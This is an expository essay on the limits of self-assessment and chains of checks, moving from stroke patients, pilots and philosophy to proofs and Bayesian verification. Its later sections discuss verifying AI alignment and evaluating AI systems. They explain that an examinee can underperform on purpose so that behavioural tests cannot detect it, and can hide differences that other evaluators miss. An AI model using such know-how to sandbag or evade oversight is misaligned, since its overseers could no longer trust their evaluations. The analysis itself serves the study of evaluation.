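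Estimates of how many paralysed patients have the condition range from 15% to 54%, depending on how doctors test for it. *The neurological implications of metacognition* gives a lower estimate of 10–18% of patients with weakness on one side soon after a stroke. The condition often fades within a few weeks.

Berti and Pia (2005), in *Shared Cortical Anatomy for Motor Awareness and Motor Control*, compared the brain damage of patients who denied their paralysis and found that denial went with damage to areas that prepare movements. They suggested that the brain may monitor a movement with the same network that produces it. *The neurological implications of metacognition* argues instead that self-monitoring works separately from action, because some patients can still plan movements they don't know they are failing to make. Many researchers now think the condition involves a wider network. For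 anyone relying on the patient's word, the exact anatomy matters less than the fact that one stroke can take away both the movement and the patient's awareness that it is gone. Engineers call this a common-cause error, a fault that affects several checks at once.

The patients' general knowledge can survive. In one test that Beccherle and colleagues describe, 73 people with brain damage looked at pairs of drawings of tasks, such as combing one's hair and folding a sheet of paper. They were as good as healthy people at judging which task was more complex. But when asked which would be harder for them now, 31% gave distorted answers. Doctors therefore often compare a patient's estimate of his abilities with his caregiver's. They also have to be careful about repeating an interview, because patients can learn the expected answers. A patient who has learned to say that his arm is paralysed is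 reporting correctly, but he may still be unaware of the paralysis.

### The pilot who may be short of oxygen

A person can also reason correctly and still receive good evidence that she hasn't. The philosopher Adam Elga introduced the standard example in an unpublished 2008 paper. In a typical version, a pilot correctly calculates from her instruments that she has enough fuel to reach a distant airport, and the calculation seems correct to her. Then she learns that the cabin may have lost pressure, and that pilots short of oxygen get such calculations wrong half the time without feeling any different.

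Philosophers call this higher-order evidence, because it concerns how well she has handled her evidence about the fuel. David Christensen argued in 2010 that it should lower her confidence. One of his examples is a medical resident who makes a diagnosis and then hears from a nurse that he has been awake for 36 hours. Christensen noticed that, oddly, such evidence doesn't affect everyone who has it in the same way. The news about the pilot's oxygen should make her less sure about the fuel, but a controller on the ground who has done the same calculation from the same figures needn't become less sure when he hears it.

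To take the warning into account, she must set her calculation aside, even though it is right, and ask how often a pilot in her situation would be right. Suppose pilots with enough oxygen are right 99% of the time, pilots without it are right 50% of the time, and the chance that she is short of oxygen is one half. Her confidence should then be

0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.745,

or about 75%. Repeating the calculation in the same thin air would add little, since whatever spoiled the first attempt could spoil the second. She would do better to put on an oxygen mask, wait a few minutes and then repeat it.

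In a 2014 paper, Maria Lasonen-Aarnio doubted that sound reasoning loses its support in this way. Suppose the pilot has correctly followed the right rule for drawing conclusions from her instruments. If the warning means that she may have misapplied that rule, she needs another rule for what to believe after the warning. She could then receive evidence that she had misapplied the second rule too. A defender of Christensen might propose a single master rule for every situation, including warnings. But someone who correctly follows the master rule believes what she should, even if she has evidence that she has misapplied it. So correct reasoning must at some point keep its support despite evidence against it, and it is hard to say why this can't already happen with the fuel calculation. Lasonen-Aarnio agreed that something is wrong with a pilot who ignores the warning. On her account, the pilot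 shows a bad disposition, because someone who ignores such warnings will also ignore them when she has made a mistake.

Michael Titelbaum defended sound reasoning in 2015, starting from the premise that nobody can rationally hold a belief while thinking that rationality forbids it. Suppose rationality required the pilot to believe she had enough fuel, but misleading evidence also made it rational for her to think that rationality forbade this belief. She could not rationally hold both attitudes. Titelbaum concluded that a false belief about what rationality requires is always irrational, however good the evidence for it may seem. If he is right, the pilot may not conclude from the warning that her instruments don't support her belief when in fact they do. Many philosophers find this too demanding, since it implies that no expert, however trustworthy, could make it reasonable for her to make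 that mistake.

Whoever is right about rationality, an airline could use sound reasoning as a standard to assess a pilot after a flight, but not to instruct her during it. If 100 pilots are short of oxygen, about 50 will get the wrong answer, and all 100 may feel that they have reasoned well. If the airline tells them to stick to sound reasoning, those who are wrong will believe they are doing so.

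In a 2009 paper, Roger White compared the alternative to reading a thermometer. We often treat another person's belief this way. If a colleague is usually right about directions and says to turn left, we think left is probably correct without asking how she worked it out. White asked whether people should treat their own judgements in the same way, as a third party would, and explored the difficulties of doing so. The pilot's 75% comes from treating her own verdict this way. It depends only on her having reached a verdict and on how often such verdicts are right. If she had made a mistake, and the figures had plainly shown that the tank was nearly empty, the same method would have given her 75% confidence in the wrong answer.

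To discount her own judgement, the pilot has to estimate the chance of low oxygen, remember the error rate and combine the two. If she is short of oxygen, she may do that badly as well. The discount is worth making, but it depends on a further judgement of her own.

David Chalmers considered a mathematician who has reason to think he has taken a drug that destroys mathematical ability. According to Reason (2017), in *A Theoretical Solution of the Mind-Body Problem*, Chalmers suggested that the man could regain his confidence by insulating himself from questions about whether he was impaired. But that would restore his confidence just as well if he had taken the drug. Reason claims to prove that no physical system can be absolutely certain even that it is conscious, and she infers that consciousness isn't wholly physical. Someone who accepts the proof could instead deny that people have this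 absolute certainty, and Reason grants that the proof does not rule out reasonable certainty.

### A fuel gauge that confirms itself

A person's record of her own judgements can be worthless as evidence that her judgement is reliable. Jonathan Vogel illustrated this in 2000 with a driver, Roxanne, who believes her fuel gauge although she has never checked it. When the gauge reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full, and therefore that the gauge was right on this occasion. After weeks of this, she concludes from the gauge's long run of successes that it is reliable.

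Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Vogel used it against reliabilism, because if the gauge happens to be reliable, a reliabilist seems committed to accepting every step. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem affects any theory that lets people gain knowledge from a source before they know it is reliable. Under such a theory, a man could "confirm" that his colour vision is reliable by looking at a series of cards and noting that each one is the colour it appears to be.

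The trouble is that Roxanne's procedure could not have gone against the gauge. Let R be the claim that the gauge is reliable, and M the record of matches in her notebook. She was certain to record a match each time, whether or not the gauge worked, so

P(M | R) = P(M | not R) = 1.

Bayes' theorem then gives P(R | M) = P(R), so her record should not change her confidence. If the needle had been stuck at "full", she would have written down the same thing. She could have learned something by comparing the gauge with the miles she had driven or the petrol she had bought, because those figures might not have matched its reading.

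People also use their own judgement to check whether that judgement is impaired. A man who often drives home after a few drinks may decide each time that he was fit to drive, and after twenty years he will have a perfect record by his own account. But he made each of those assessments after drinking, with the judgement he was supposed to be testing. Counting the dents in his car would be a better test. His confidence that he is fit to drive isn't evidence that he can tell, but if he is ever sure that he is unfit, his passengers should believe him. Few people in good condition say that they are unfit without some other motive, so an admission is usually stronger evidence than a denial.

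### Testing whether one is awake

This difficulty is extreme in dreams, because a dream may supply both the test and its result. Wright's man who pinches himself may have dreamed the pinch. *Regarding reality* (Edelman, 2011) extends the argument to any test. A dreamer can look for something bizarre, but an event is bizarre only compared with ordinary life. He must therefore remember how things normally go and judge whether the present departs from that by more than chance would explain. The process that produces the strange events in a dream can also alter this memory.

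Edelman, a psychologist, asks whether cryptography could protect the baseline. A computer can detect changes to a file by checking it with a secret key. But a dream could alter the key, or make the dreamer believe the check had succeeded. He concludes that the rational course is to take reality at face value. For the same reason, he rejects the "totems" in the film *Inception*, small objects the characters use to tell whether they are awake.

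His argument rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't give an error rate. Dreams can distort memory, but not always thoroughly. Edelman himself observes that sleepers sometimes notice strangeness and then wake up or become lucid, meaning they know they are dreaming. In sleep laboratories, lucid dreamers have signalled this to researchers with prearranged eye movements. So looking for strangeness can reveal a dream, though it also produces false alarms because waking life is sometimes strange. Finding nothing odd is much weaker evidence of being awake, since most dreamers find nothing odd either.

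Bernard Williams pointed out in 1978 that even if a dreamer can't tell that he is dreaming, it doesn't follow that a waking person can't tell that he is awake. That seems right, and a similar point applies to sobriety. A sober man may know that he is sober, although a drunk man would wrongly say the same. But a person who hears only "I'm sober" can't tell whether the speaker is sober.

Wright argued in 1991 that the sceptical argument from dreaming defeats itself. He imagined a state called maundering, which is to reasoning what dreaming is to perception. Someone who is maundering seems to herself to be reasoning clearly, but she is not. The sceptic says that we cannot rely on our senses unless we have first established that we are not dreaming, which we can never do. By the same argument, we cannot rely on our reasoning, because we can never establish that we are not maundering. But the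 sceptic's argument itself depends on reasoning, so if it is sound we have no right to rely on it, and something in it must be wrong. Wright's reply addresses a doubt about everyone's reasoning at all times, but it does not help the pilot, who has a particular reason to think that she may be maundering now and that the controller is not.

### Baselines and rules made in advance

The sleep-restricted volunteers could not feel their decline, but it showed in their response times. Van Dongen and colleagues compared each day's lapses with the same person's performance before the short nights began. The doctor at the power station could do this for herself by taking the ten-minute test on several mornings when she is well rested, writing down the results, and taking it again before she reads a trace at night. A clock times her responses, and her tiredness can't alter a baseline she wrote down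 when rested. She only has to judge whether one number is much larger than another, which is easier than judging her own alertness.

She needs to have been well rested when she recorded the baseline. If she starts after a month of short nights, she will be comparing one tired performance with another. She also needs to repeat the test. In *Predicting vigilance vulnerability during 1 and 2 weeks of sleep restriction*, people allowed five hours a night and those allowed six and a half got worse at about the same rate in the first week. In the second week, lapses increased more than twice as fast as before in the five-hour group, but at about the same rate as before in the other group. A doctor who decided after a week of testing herself that five hours suited her would have stopped too early.

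A good score on the vigilance test doesn't show that the doctor's other abilities are intact. Banks and Dinges report that people differ greatly in how much sleep loss affects them, and that some who have increasing trouble with memory tasks still do well on the test. Reading a brain trace takes more than fast reactions, so a bad score is a better reason for the doctor to stop than a good score is for her to continue.

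She still has to decide what to do about a bad score, and at four in the morning she may persuade herself that it doesn't matter. She can partly guard against this by choosing a rule while she is fit, such as calling a colleague if she has five more lapses than usual. US aviation rules similarly require pilots of unpressurised aircraft to use supplemental oxygen the whole time they are above a cabin altitude of 14,000 feet, however well they feel. The rule depends on an altimeter reading, so a pilot can follow it without settling whether Christensen or Lasonen-Aarnio is right about her reasoning.

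The person must still be able to carry out the test, see the result and remember the rule. Slight tiredness or the early effects of thin air usually leave these abilities intact, but severe oxygen shortage may not. A stroke patient with anosognosia could have made a good rule the week before his stroke, to call for help if he ever failed to lift his left arm. After the stroke, he would try to lift it, believe he had, and see no reason to call.

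## What the mathematical impossibility results show

A stroke patient who believes he has lifted a paralysed arm is wrong because his brain is damaged. But logicians have proved that some systems can't certify themselves even when nothing is wrong with them. Each theorem has its own assumptions, and people don't meet most of them, so the theorems don't show that people can't certify themselves or one another.

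### Systems that cannot prove their own consistency

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, is about formal systems, which consist of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving further statements from them. A system is consistent if its rules never yield both a statement and its denial. Gödel showed that a consistent system contains no proof of its own consistency if it includes basic arithmetic and a computer could list its axioms.

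In 1955 Martin Löb proved a more general result. Write □P for "the system contains a proof of P". Löb's theorem is:

If the system proves □P → P, then it proves P.

The statement □P → P means that if the system has a proof of P, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, a system can prove this statement only when it can also prove P itself. It follows that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A consistent system has no proof of 0 = 1. If it could prove that no such proof exists, it could also prove □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, since an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. By Löb's theorem, it would then prove 0 = 1 and be inconsistent.

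Someone who doubted the system would have gained nothing from such a proof, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, including the statement that it is consistent. The theorem's more serious consequence is that a powerful system can't be proved consistent from inside a weaker and safer part of it, since the part can't prove anything the whole system can't. Any consistency proof therefore has to assume something the system doesn't contain. Gerhard Gentzen proved arithmetic consistent in 1936 using a principle about infinite orderings, but a sceptic can then ask why anyone should believe that principle.

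*Can we know the Whole Truth?* (Panigrahy, 2018) shows how checking a checker leads to a regress. Let V be a program that checks proofs that other programs always finish running. A program P can treat its input as a program paired with a proof. P runs V on the pair, and if V accepts the proof, P runs the program on the same input and gives the opposite answer. As long as V never accepts a bad proof, P always finishes. But V can't accept any proof of this, because P, given itself and that proof as input, would have to give the opposite of its own answer. A stronger checker, with the extra axiom that V is right about whatever it accepts, can accept a proof that P always finishes. The same construction then gives a new program whose proof the stronger checker can't accept, and so on without end.

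This regress is less worrying than it looks, because all the doubt is about the first checker, V, and adding levels doesn't increase it. Anyone who trusts V has good reason to trust the second checker, whose only extra axiom is that V is right, but the later checkers don't help someone who doubts V.

The mathematical impossibility results don't address whether a person is mentally fit to make judgments. A drunk doctor's judgments may be consistent and all wrong. People also hold contradictory beliefs and revise them when someone points out the contradiction, so they aren't the kind of system Gödel's theorem describes.

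### One checker for all programs

Rice's theorem, from 1953, covers properties of computer programs that depend only on what a program outputs for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it.

Suppose the property is that a program outputs "unfit" whenever a reaction time exceeds half a second. For any program M, we can write a new one that first runs M, ignores the result, and then applies the half-second rule correctly. The new program has the property exactly when M stops, because if M runs forever, the new program never outputs anything. An algorithm that could check every program for the property could therefore determine whether any given program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

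Rice's theorem shows that every checking algorithm fails on some program, but no single program defeats every algorithm. Thinking that one does would repeat the quantifier mistake. For any given program, either the algorithm that always outputs "yes" or the one that always outputs "no" is right. An examiner still needs a proof to find out which. She can often get one, especially if the programmer wrote the program with a proof in mind. She can also use a checker that is allowed to output "don't know", since Rice's theorem doesn't prevent such a checker from being right whenever it does give an answer.

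### Towers of verifiers

Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, applies the regress to the people and programs that check proofs. Mathematicians make mistakes (he cites an estimate that at least a third of mathematical publications contain errors). Proof-checking programs also make mistakes, so each verifier needs another to check it. The chain typically ends in a single human being, whose inner workings nobody can verify with present technology and perhaps not even in principle. A program that verifies itself does not end the regress, because an error in it could make it report that it is correct.

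Yampolskiy calls unverifiability a more general result than Gödel's incompleteness, but he argues for it informally rather than proving a theorem. His argument is essentially the six-step argument about chains of checks, and it rules out only a 100% guarantee. He says that confidence can keep rising towards certainty as we do more verification. This may be too optimistic, since verifiers who share a fault can all miss the same error. He ends by noting that his own argument isn't guaranteed to be correct either, "but probably is".

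Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, tries to formalize the regress as a theorem. He considers programs that rewrite themselves according to some rule, and assumes the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Under this assumption and a few technical conditions, he proves that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the next rewrite will leave its safety unchanged. The proof applies Rice's theorem to a new property, which a program has if it is safe both before and after the rewrite or unsafe both times.

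He then imagines a tower in which a second system supervises the first, a third supervises the second, and so on. A supervisor weaker than the system below it would see only part of that system's behaviour and could miss a violation in the rest. So he requires each supervisor to be a fully general program that also rewrites itself. The theorem then applies at every level, and he concludes that no finite tower can certify the system at the bottom.

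The theorem about rewriting is sound, but the conclusion about towers doesn't follow from it. The theorem rules out a single method that works for all supervisors, but a tower consists of particular supervisors, and someone may be able to prove that one of them will stay reliable. A supervisor can also be simpler than the system below it if that system has to supply a proof of its own safety, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

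Gumbau Mezquita also claims that no algorithm can predict whether a program already known to be safe will stay safe. His example contradicts this. In it, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer to every input, and each rewrite restricts the program to a single input. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, which is easy to predict. But no algorithm can tell whether the program was safe to begin with.

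He grants that a single fixed, finite system can be checked by exhaustive search, though the search may be hopelessly long. Chess, for example, has about 10⁴⁴ positions. For real machines, this practical obstacle probably matters more than undecidability. A doctor, her supervisor and the medical director are not a tower of the kind he describes, since nobody needs to know how they would respond to every possible input. The person at the top still goes unchecked, but the six-step argument already showed that without any theory of computation.

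### Observers inside what they observe

Two results from the foundations of physics rely on the observer being part of the world. Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, shows that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains her. This holds in both classical and quantum physics, whether or not the system behaves randomly. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) explains the classical case by noting that the observer has fewer degrees of freedom than the whole system.

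Suppose a doctor who can be in any of 1,000 states shares a room with an operator who can be in any of 10. The room then has 10,000 possible states, but the doctor has only 1,000 ways to register them, so some different states of the room must leave her in the same state. She therefore can't have a complete description of the room with herself in it, but no examiner needs one. She may still be able to tell whether the operator is asleep, since that requires her to distinguish only two kinds of state.

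Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, studies "inference devices," which combine an apparatus with whoever interprets its output. A scientist hasn't observed a tree falling if a camera recorded it but he can't decrypt the video. Someone sets the device up to answer a yes-or-no question about the world. The device can infer a fact if, for every such question about that fact, some setting guarantees the right answer. Wolpert proves that if any setting of one device can occur together with any setting of another, at most one of the two can infer the other's answers.

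The ferry officers Ana and Ben illustrate the proof. Ana has to say whether Ben's answer is "yes", and at the same time Ben has to say whether Ana's answer is "no". If A and B are their answers, with 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", Ana is right exactly when A = B, and Ben is right exactly when B = −A. Exactly one of them is right every time, so if Ana is right in 90% of trials, Ben is right in 10%. The limit therefore applies to fallible observers too.

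This limit is narrow, though. Ana could predict Ben's answers perfectly if he weren't also predicting hers. They can also test each other for alcohol and both be right, because whether Ben is sober doesn't depend on what he is about to say about Ana. Wolpert's later *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) proves that no two devices can "strongly" infer each other. To do so, each would have to be able to control how the other is set up, and examiners don't normally need that kind of control over each other.

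### What an observer cannot tell apart

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives a more useful result for checking people. The paper is about evaluating AI systems, but most of the mathematics applies to any observer whose responses depend on what she perceives. Mahran represents an observer by a partition, which divides all possible situations into classes. Two situations belong to the same class if the observer can't tell them apart.

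Suppose the ferry's helmsman is rested, tired or drunk. Ana times his reactions and Ben tests his breath.

| Helmsman | Ana's reaction test | Ben's breath test |
|---|---|---|
| Rested | normal | no alcohol |
| Tired | slow | no alcohol |
| Drunk | slow | alcohol |

Ana's partition is {rested}, {tired, drunk}, and Ben's is {rested, tired}, {drunk}.

Mahran's basic lemma is that a verdict can't distinguish situations that the observer perceives as the same. If P(s) is what the observer perceives in situation s, and she works out her verdict f from that alone, then f(s) = g(P(s)) for some method g. If P(tired) = P(drunk), then f(tired) = f(drunk), whatever g is. Even with twenty years' experience and an excellent manual, Ana will give a tired helmsman and a drunk one the same verdict if she perceives them as the same. If she calls every slow helmsman drunk, she will be wrong about all the tired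 ones.

The lemma doesn't determine what Ana's partition is. If she smells whisky while timing the helmsman, she has more to go on than the stopwatch and may be able to tell that he is drunk. Only an experiment can show which states a real examiner confuses.

Ana therefore can't discover which states she confuses from her own tests alone. She might test a tired man on Monday and a drunk man on Tuesday and get a slow result both times. As far as she can tell, both men were in the same state. Her problem differs from the stroke patient's because her mind and her stopwatch are both working perfectly. Mahran notes an exception. Seeing the two men side by side would be a new situation, and she might notice a difference then.

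Otherwise she has to learn about the confusion from someone who can tell the two states apart. If Ben finds alcohol on one man's breath and not on the other's, Ana learns that there is a difference she missed. She doesn't yet know whether Ben has interpreted that difference correctly.

### When a second observer helps

Mahran combines observers by taking what he calls the join of their partitions. In the join, two situations are in the same class only if every observer puts them in the same class. Ben separates drunk from rested and tired, and Ana separates rested from tired and drunk. Their join is therefore {rested}, {tired}, {drunk}. Together they can tell all three states apart, although each alone can distinguish only two classes.

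Another observer helps exactly when he can distinguish two situations that all the others confuse. Any number of additional officers with stopwatches would add nothing here, but Ben helps even though he is no sharper than Ana overall. So a captain who wants a better check doesn't need an examiner who is better than Ana at everything, and such an examiner may not exist.

The captain does have to keep both results. If he asks only whether either officer found a problem, he will hear "yes" for both a tired helmsman and a drunk one, and will again be unable to tell them apart.

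The helmsman may also describe his own condition, which adds a source of information that he controls. Mahran proves that a person can use such a source to hide only the differences that all the other sources miss. If Ana is the only examiner, a drunk helmsman can say he is tired without being caught, but he can't say he is rested, because his slow reactions would show that he isn't. Once Ben tests him as well, neither lie works. This holds only if somebody compares the sources and the helmsman can't influence Ana's or Ben's results.

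The conclusion that Ana and Ben can tell everything apart holds only for the three states on the list. A helmsman who had taken a sedative would also be slow with no alcohol on his breath, and both officers would put him in the same class as the tired one. To discover this they would need a third observer, who might have gaps of his own. Mahran describes this as a regress of evaluators. Any finite list of situations has a finest possible partition, and observers could reach it in a finite number of steps, but they can't establish from their own perceptions that they have reached it.

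### Why passing sets a minimum

Mahran also asks what one observer can learn about another by testing them. In his example, a judge marks worked solutions to sums. There are twenty possible solutions, each with a final answer from 0 to 9 and either valid or flawed reasoning, but the judge reads only the final answer. He shows the examinee a solution, she replies with another, and he accepts any reply with the same final answer because it looks the same to him.

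An examinee who misreads 8 as 3 will fail because she gives the same reply to a solution ending in 3 and one ending in 8, and that reply can't be acceptable for both. An examinee who reads every answer correctly will pass even if she can't follow the reasoning. Another who can also follow the reasoning, but answers as if she couldn't, will pass too, and the judge will get identical replies from both.

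Someone who passes on all twenty solutions can therefore distinguish at least everything the judge can, but the judge can't tell whether she can distinguish more. Adding more sums won't change this as long as the judge reads only the answers. A second judge who reads the reasoning would let a willing examinee show that she follows it. But if she prefers to look less able, she can keep giving the same replies, and she will seem to both judges unable to follow an argument.

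People can likewise pretend to be less capable than they are, but it is much harder to pretend the opposite. A recruit who wants to avoid military service can misread an eye chart on purpose, but he can't read letters he can't see. If a person may be lying, a pass is therefore good evidence of ability, provided he couldn't get the answers beforehand, but a failure is not good evidence of inability. According to Mahran, no test of behaviour can expose someone who imitates a weaker person exactly. Most malingerers are presumably less skilful, but an odd pattern of mistakes suggests pretence only if the examiner knows what mistakes people with poor eyesight make.

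An examinee who can't tell 3 from 8 might still pass by guessing. If she answers 3 with probability p and 8 otherwise, her chance of being right on both solutions is p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. If the judge repeats the pair five times, her chance of passing every time is at most 1/4⁵, or 1 in 1,024. But this test works only if the judge includes both solutions. With a thousand possible states, there are 499,500 pairs an examinee could confuse, and no judge will try them all.

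A pass also shows only that the person can draw certain distinctions, not that she can use them well. Someone could pass the judge's test by copying out each solution without understanding it.

### Observers who make mistakes

Mahran's observers always perceive a given situation in the same way and carry nothing over from one question to the next. Real examiners are inconsistent and learn as they go, so the theory, with its exact partition, holds only approximately for them. Suppose each of the helmsman's responses is slow 90% of the time when he is tired and 80% of the time when he is drunk. Ana learns almost nothing from one response about whether he is tired or drunk. But if she times 100 responses, and each varies independently, she can expect about 90 slow ones from a tired man and 80 from a drunk one. If she calls him tired when she counts more than 85 and drunk otherwise, she will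 be right more than nine times out of ten.

Repeating a test can therefore separate two states that a single reading hardly distinguishes. If the figure were 90% in both states, no amount of repetition or cleverer analysis would help, and she would need a different kind of test, such as Ben's. This part of Mahran's theory applies to people, and it holds even if no one demands certainty.

The theorems of Gödel, Löb and Rice do not establish how often a check goes wrong. They are compatible with both a checker that errs once in a million cases and one that is useless.

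## How much confidence survives along a chain of checks

To judge how far to trust a test's verdict, a manager needs to know how often the test errs and the base rate, which is how common the condition is among the people tested. Suppose a company tests 1,000 control-room operators, 2% of whom are impaired, with a test whose sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

| | Impaired | Fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
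| Test flags the operator | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Test passes the operator | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The test correctly classifies 90% of impaired operators and 90% of fit ones, but only 18 of the 116 operators it flags, or 16%, are impaired. The other 98 are false alarms, because fit operators outnumber impaired ones by 49 to 1. Of the operators who pass, 99.8% are fit, but 98% of all the operators were fit to begin with.

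The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) describes a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, who take a polygraph test with an accuracy index of 0.90. The index is the chance that a randomly chosen liar looks more deceptive on the test than a randomly chosen honest person, so guessing would score 0.5. The examiners can choose a cutoff that catches most of the spies or one that clears most of the loyal employees.

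| | Employees who fail | Spies among them | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive setting | 1,606 | 8 | 2 |
| Strict setting | 41 | 2 | 8 |

On the sensitive setting, about one in 200 of the employees who fail is a spy. On the strict setting, one in 20 is a spy, but eight of the ten spies pass. The strict setting classifies more than 99.5% of the employees correctly, but passing everyone without a test would classify 99.9% correctly.

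Even these figures overstate the polygraph's accuracy. The National Research Council found a median accuracy index of 0.86 in laboratory studies and expected the test to do worse in real screening, partly because the questions are vague. An honest employee may not know, for example, whether she has "ever" revealed classified information to somebody unauthorised. The council concluded that the test was not accurate enough to rely on for screening employees, although it might deter spies who believed it worked.

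The council also compared security screening with medicine, where doctors who screen for a rare disease generally have either a much more accurate test or a better one to follow it up. The polygraph has no such follow-up. For the operators, even a second test with the same error rates would help. It would flag about 16 of the 18 impaired operators and 10 of the 98 fit ones, so 62% of those flagged twice would be impaired. This assumes that a fit operator who has had one false alarm is no more likely than other fit operators to have another. If the 98 have naturally slow reactions, a second reaction test may flag nearly all of them again.

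### What a pass is worth

The likelihood ratio separates the strength of a piece of evidence from the base rate. For a pass, it is

P(pass | fit) / P(pass | impaired),

where the vertical bar means "given that the person is". Multiplying the odds that somebody is fit by this ratio gives the odds after the pass. In the example, the ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9. The odds that an operator is fit start at 49 to 1 and rise to 441 to 1, which matches the 882 fit and 2 impaired operators in the table. A ratio of 1 would mean that the pass was worth nothing.

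On the polygraph's strict setting, failing the test multiplies the odds that someone is a spy by about 51, which is strong evidence. But the odds were only 1 to 999 before the test, so the person is still probably loyal.

So far the test has had no interpreter who might be unfit. Suppose now that the night-shift doctor at the power station reads an operator's brain trace. When she is fit, she passes 90% of fit operators and 10% of impaired ones. When she is unfit, she is guessing and passes half of each. If q is the probability that she is fit, a pass from her has the likelihood ratio

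(0.9q + 0.5(1 − q)) / (0.1q + 0.5(1 − q)).

If nobody has examined the doctor and 90% of doctors in her position are fit, the likelihood ratio for her finding that the operator is fit is 0.86/0.14, or 6.14. If she were certainly fit, it would be 9. A manager who had thought the operator equally likely to be fit or impaired would now be 86% confident that he was fit, compared with 90% if the doctor were certainly fit.

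The manager then asks a supervisor to examine the doctor. Nobody has examined the supervisor, but assume that she also has a 90% chance of being fit and makes the same errors about doctors as doctors make about operators. Her pass then multiplies the odds that the doctor is fit by 6.14, from 9 to 1 to about 55 to 1. This raises q to 98.2%, so the doctor's pass now multiplies the odds that the operator is fit by 8.34.

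If the medical director now passes the supervisor, the ratio for the supervisor's pass rises from 6.14 to 8.34. The odds that the doctor is fit rise to 75 to 1, and the ratio for the doctor's pass is then 8.50. A third level of checking adds less than 0.01 to the doctor's ratio, which stays below 8.51 however many levels are added. It never reaches 9, because even a supervisor who was certainly fit would pass one unfit doctor in ten.

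The regress of competence looks much less alarming in these terms. The first check on the doctor is worth having, and all the others together add less than 0.2 to the ratio. But this assumes that an unexamined person is fit 90% of the time. If the figure were 50%, the ratio would start at 2.33, rise to 3.55 after one check and 4.32 after two, and approach 5. Each level would help more, but even an endless series of checks would leave the manager worse off than he would be relying on an unexamined doctor from a group in which 90% are fit.

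### A fault that every checker shares

The calculation also assumed that each interpreter is fit or unfit independently of the others. Suppose instead there is a 5% chance that everyone at the power station learned to read traces from a manual with a serious mistake. If they did, their verdicts on operators would be no better than guesses, but they would still pass one another as often as before, because they check one another's readings against the same manual.

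| Checks on the doctor | No shared fault | 5% chance of a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.14 | 5.33 |
| One level | 8.34 | 6.89 |
| Two levels | 8.50 | 7.00 |
| Doctor certainly fit, apart from any shared fault | 9 | 7.33 |

Adding levels cannot raise the ratio above 7.33, and with these error rates it does not exceed about 7.01. The checks make the manager more confident that the doctor is rested and competent, but the chance of a bad manual stays at exactly 5%. He could learn more by comparing a few readings with a different hospital's than by adding several more levels of supervision.

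If a shared fault instead makes everybody guess about one another as well as about the operators, a series of passes is evidence against that fault, because guessers would probably have failed somebody by now. The ratio then reaches 7.83 after two levels and keeps rising towards 8.51.

The reverse happens if the fault makes people pass everybody, as a lot of alcohol or carbon monoxide might. The ratio then rises from 4.74 with no check on the doctor to 5.52 with one level of checking, but falls to 5.22 with two levels and 4.84 with three. Competent checkers fail some people, including one fit person in ten, so a long unbroken row of passes increasingly suggests that the checkers would pass anyone. With enough levels, the operator's pass would be almost no evidence that the operator is fit.

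### Chains that rest on no certainty

The American philosopher C. I. Lewis concluded in 1929 that if anything is to be probable, something must be certain, because he thought probabilities could not rest on further probabilities without end. If a claim is 90% probable given a second claim, which is 90% probable given a third, and so on, he would multiply the figures. After 50 steps, the result is about half of one per cent, and it keeps falling towards zero as steps are added.

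Atkinson and Peijnenburg show in *Fading Foundations* (2017) that this is a mistake, and trace its history. Bertrand Russell made the same argument independently in 1948. Hans Reichenbach pointed out the error to him in a letter, and Russell conceded it three weeks later. Lewis did not concede, and in 1951 he challenged Reichenbach to prove that an endless chain of probabilities could give a result other than zero. Reichenbach died in 1953, apparently without having tried, and Atkinson and Peijnenburg supply the proof.

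Lewis had forgotten that a claim can be true even when its support is false. An analyser that nobody has calibrated may still give the right reading. If A is the claim and B its support, the probability of A is

P(A) = P(A | B) P(B) + P(A | not B) P(not B),

and Lewis had left out the second half. Suppose that A has a probability of 0.9 if B is true and 0.2 if B is false. Then

P(A) = 0.2 + 0.7 P(B).

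If B depends on C in the same way, substituting gives

P(A) = 0.2 + 0.7(0.2 + 0.7 P(C)) = 0.34 + 0.49 P(C).

With each link, the number multiplying the last claim shrinks by a factor of 0.7, so after n links it is 0.7ⁿ. The other part grows towards 0.2/(1 − 0.7), or two thirds. This table shows the probability of A when the ground, meaning the claim at the far end of the chain, is certainly true or certainly false:

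| Links | Ground true | Ground false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

If each claim in the chain has probability α when its support is true and β when its support is false, the claim's probability approaches β/(1 − α + β) as the chain grows. Lewis was right about the special case where β is zero, meaning no claim is true unless its support is.

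This seems to help the defenders of infinite chains of reasons, and it answers the complaint that merely conditional support can never add up to anything. But after twenty links, the truth of the ground hardly affects the probability of A, so neither doubting the ground nor verifying it would change much. The limit of two thirds comes entirely from the figures 0.9 and 0.2. With 0.5 and 0.2, the limit would be two sevenths, and A would probably be false.

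The claim at the end of the chain also loses influence slowly when the links are reliable. If each claim has a probability of 0.99 when the next one is true and 0.01 when it is false, the final claim keeps 82% of its influence after ten links. Someone with a short chain of reliable checks should therefore still care what is at the end of it.

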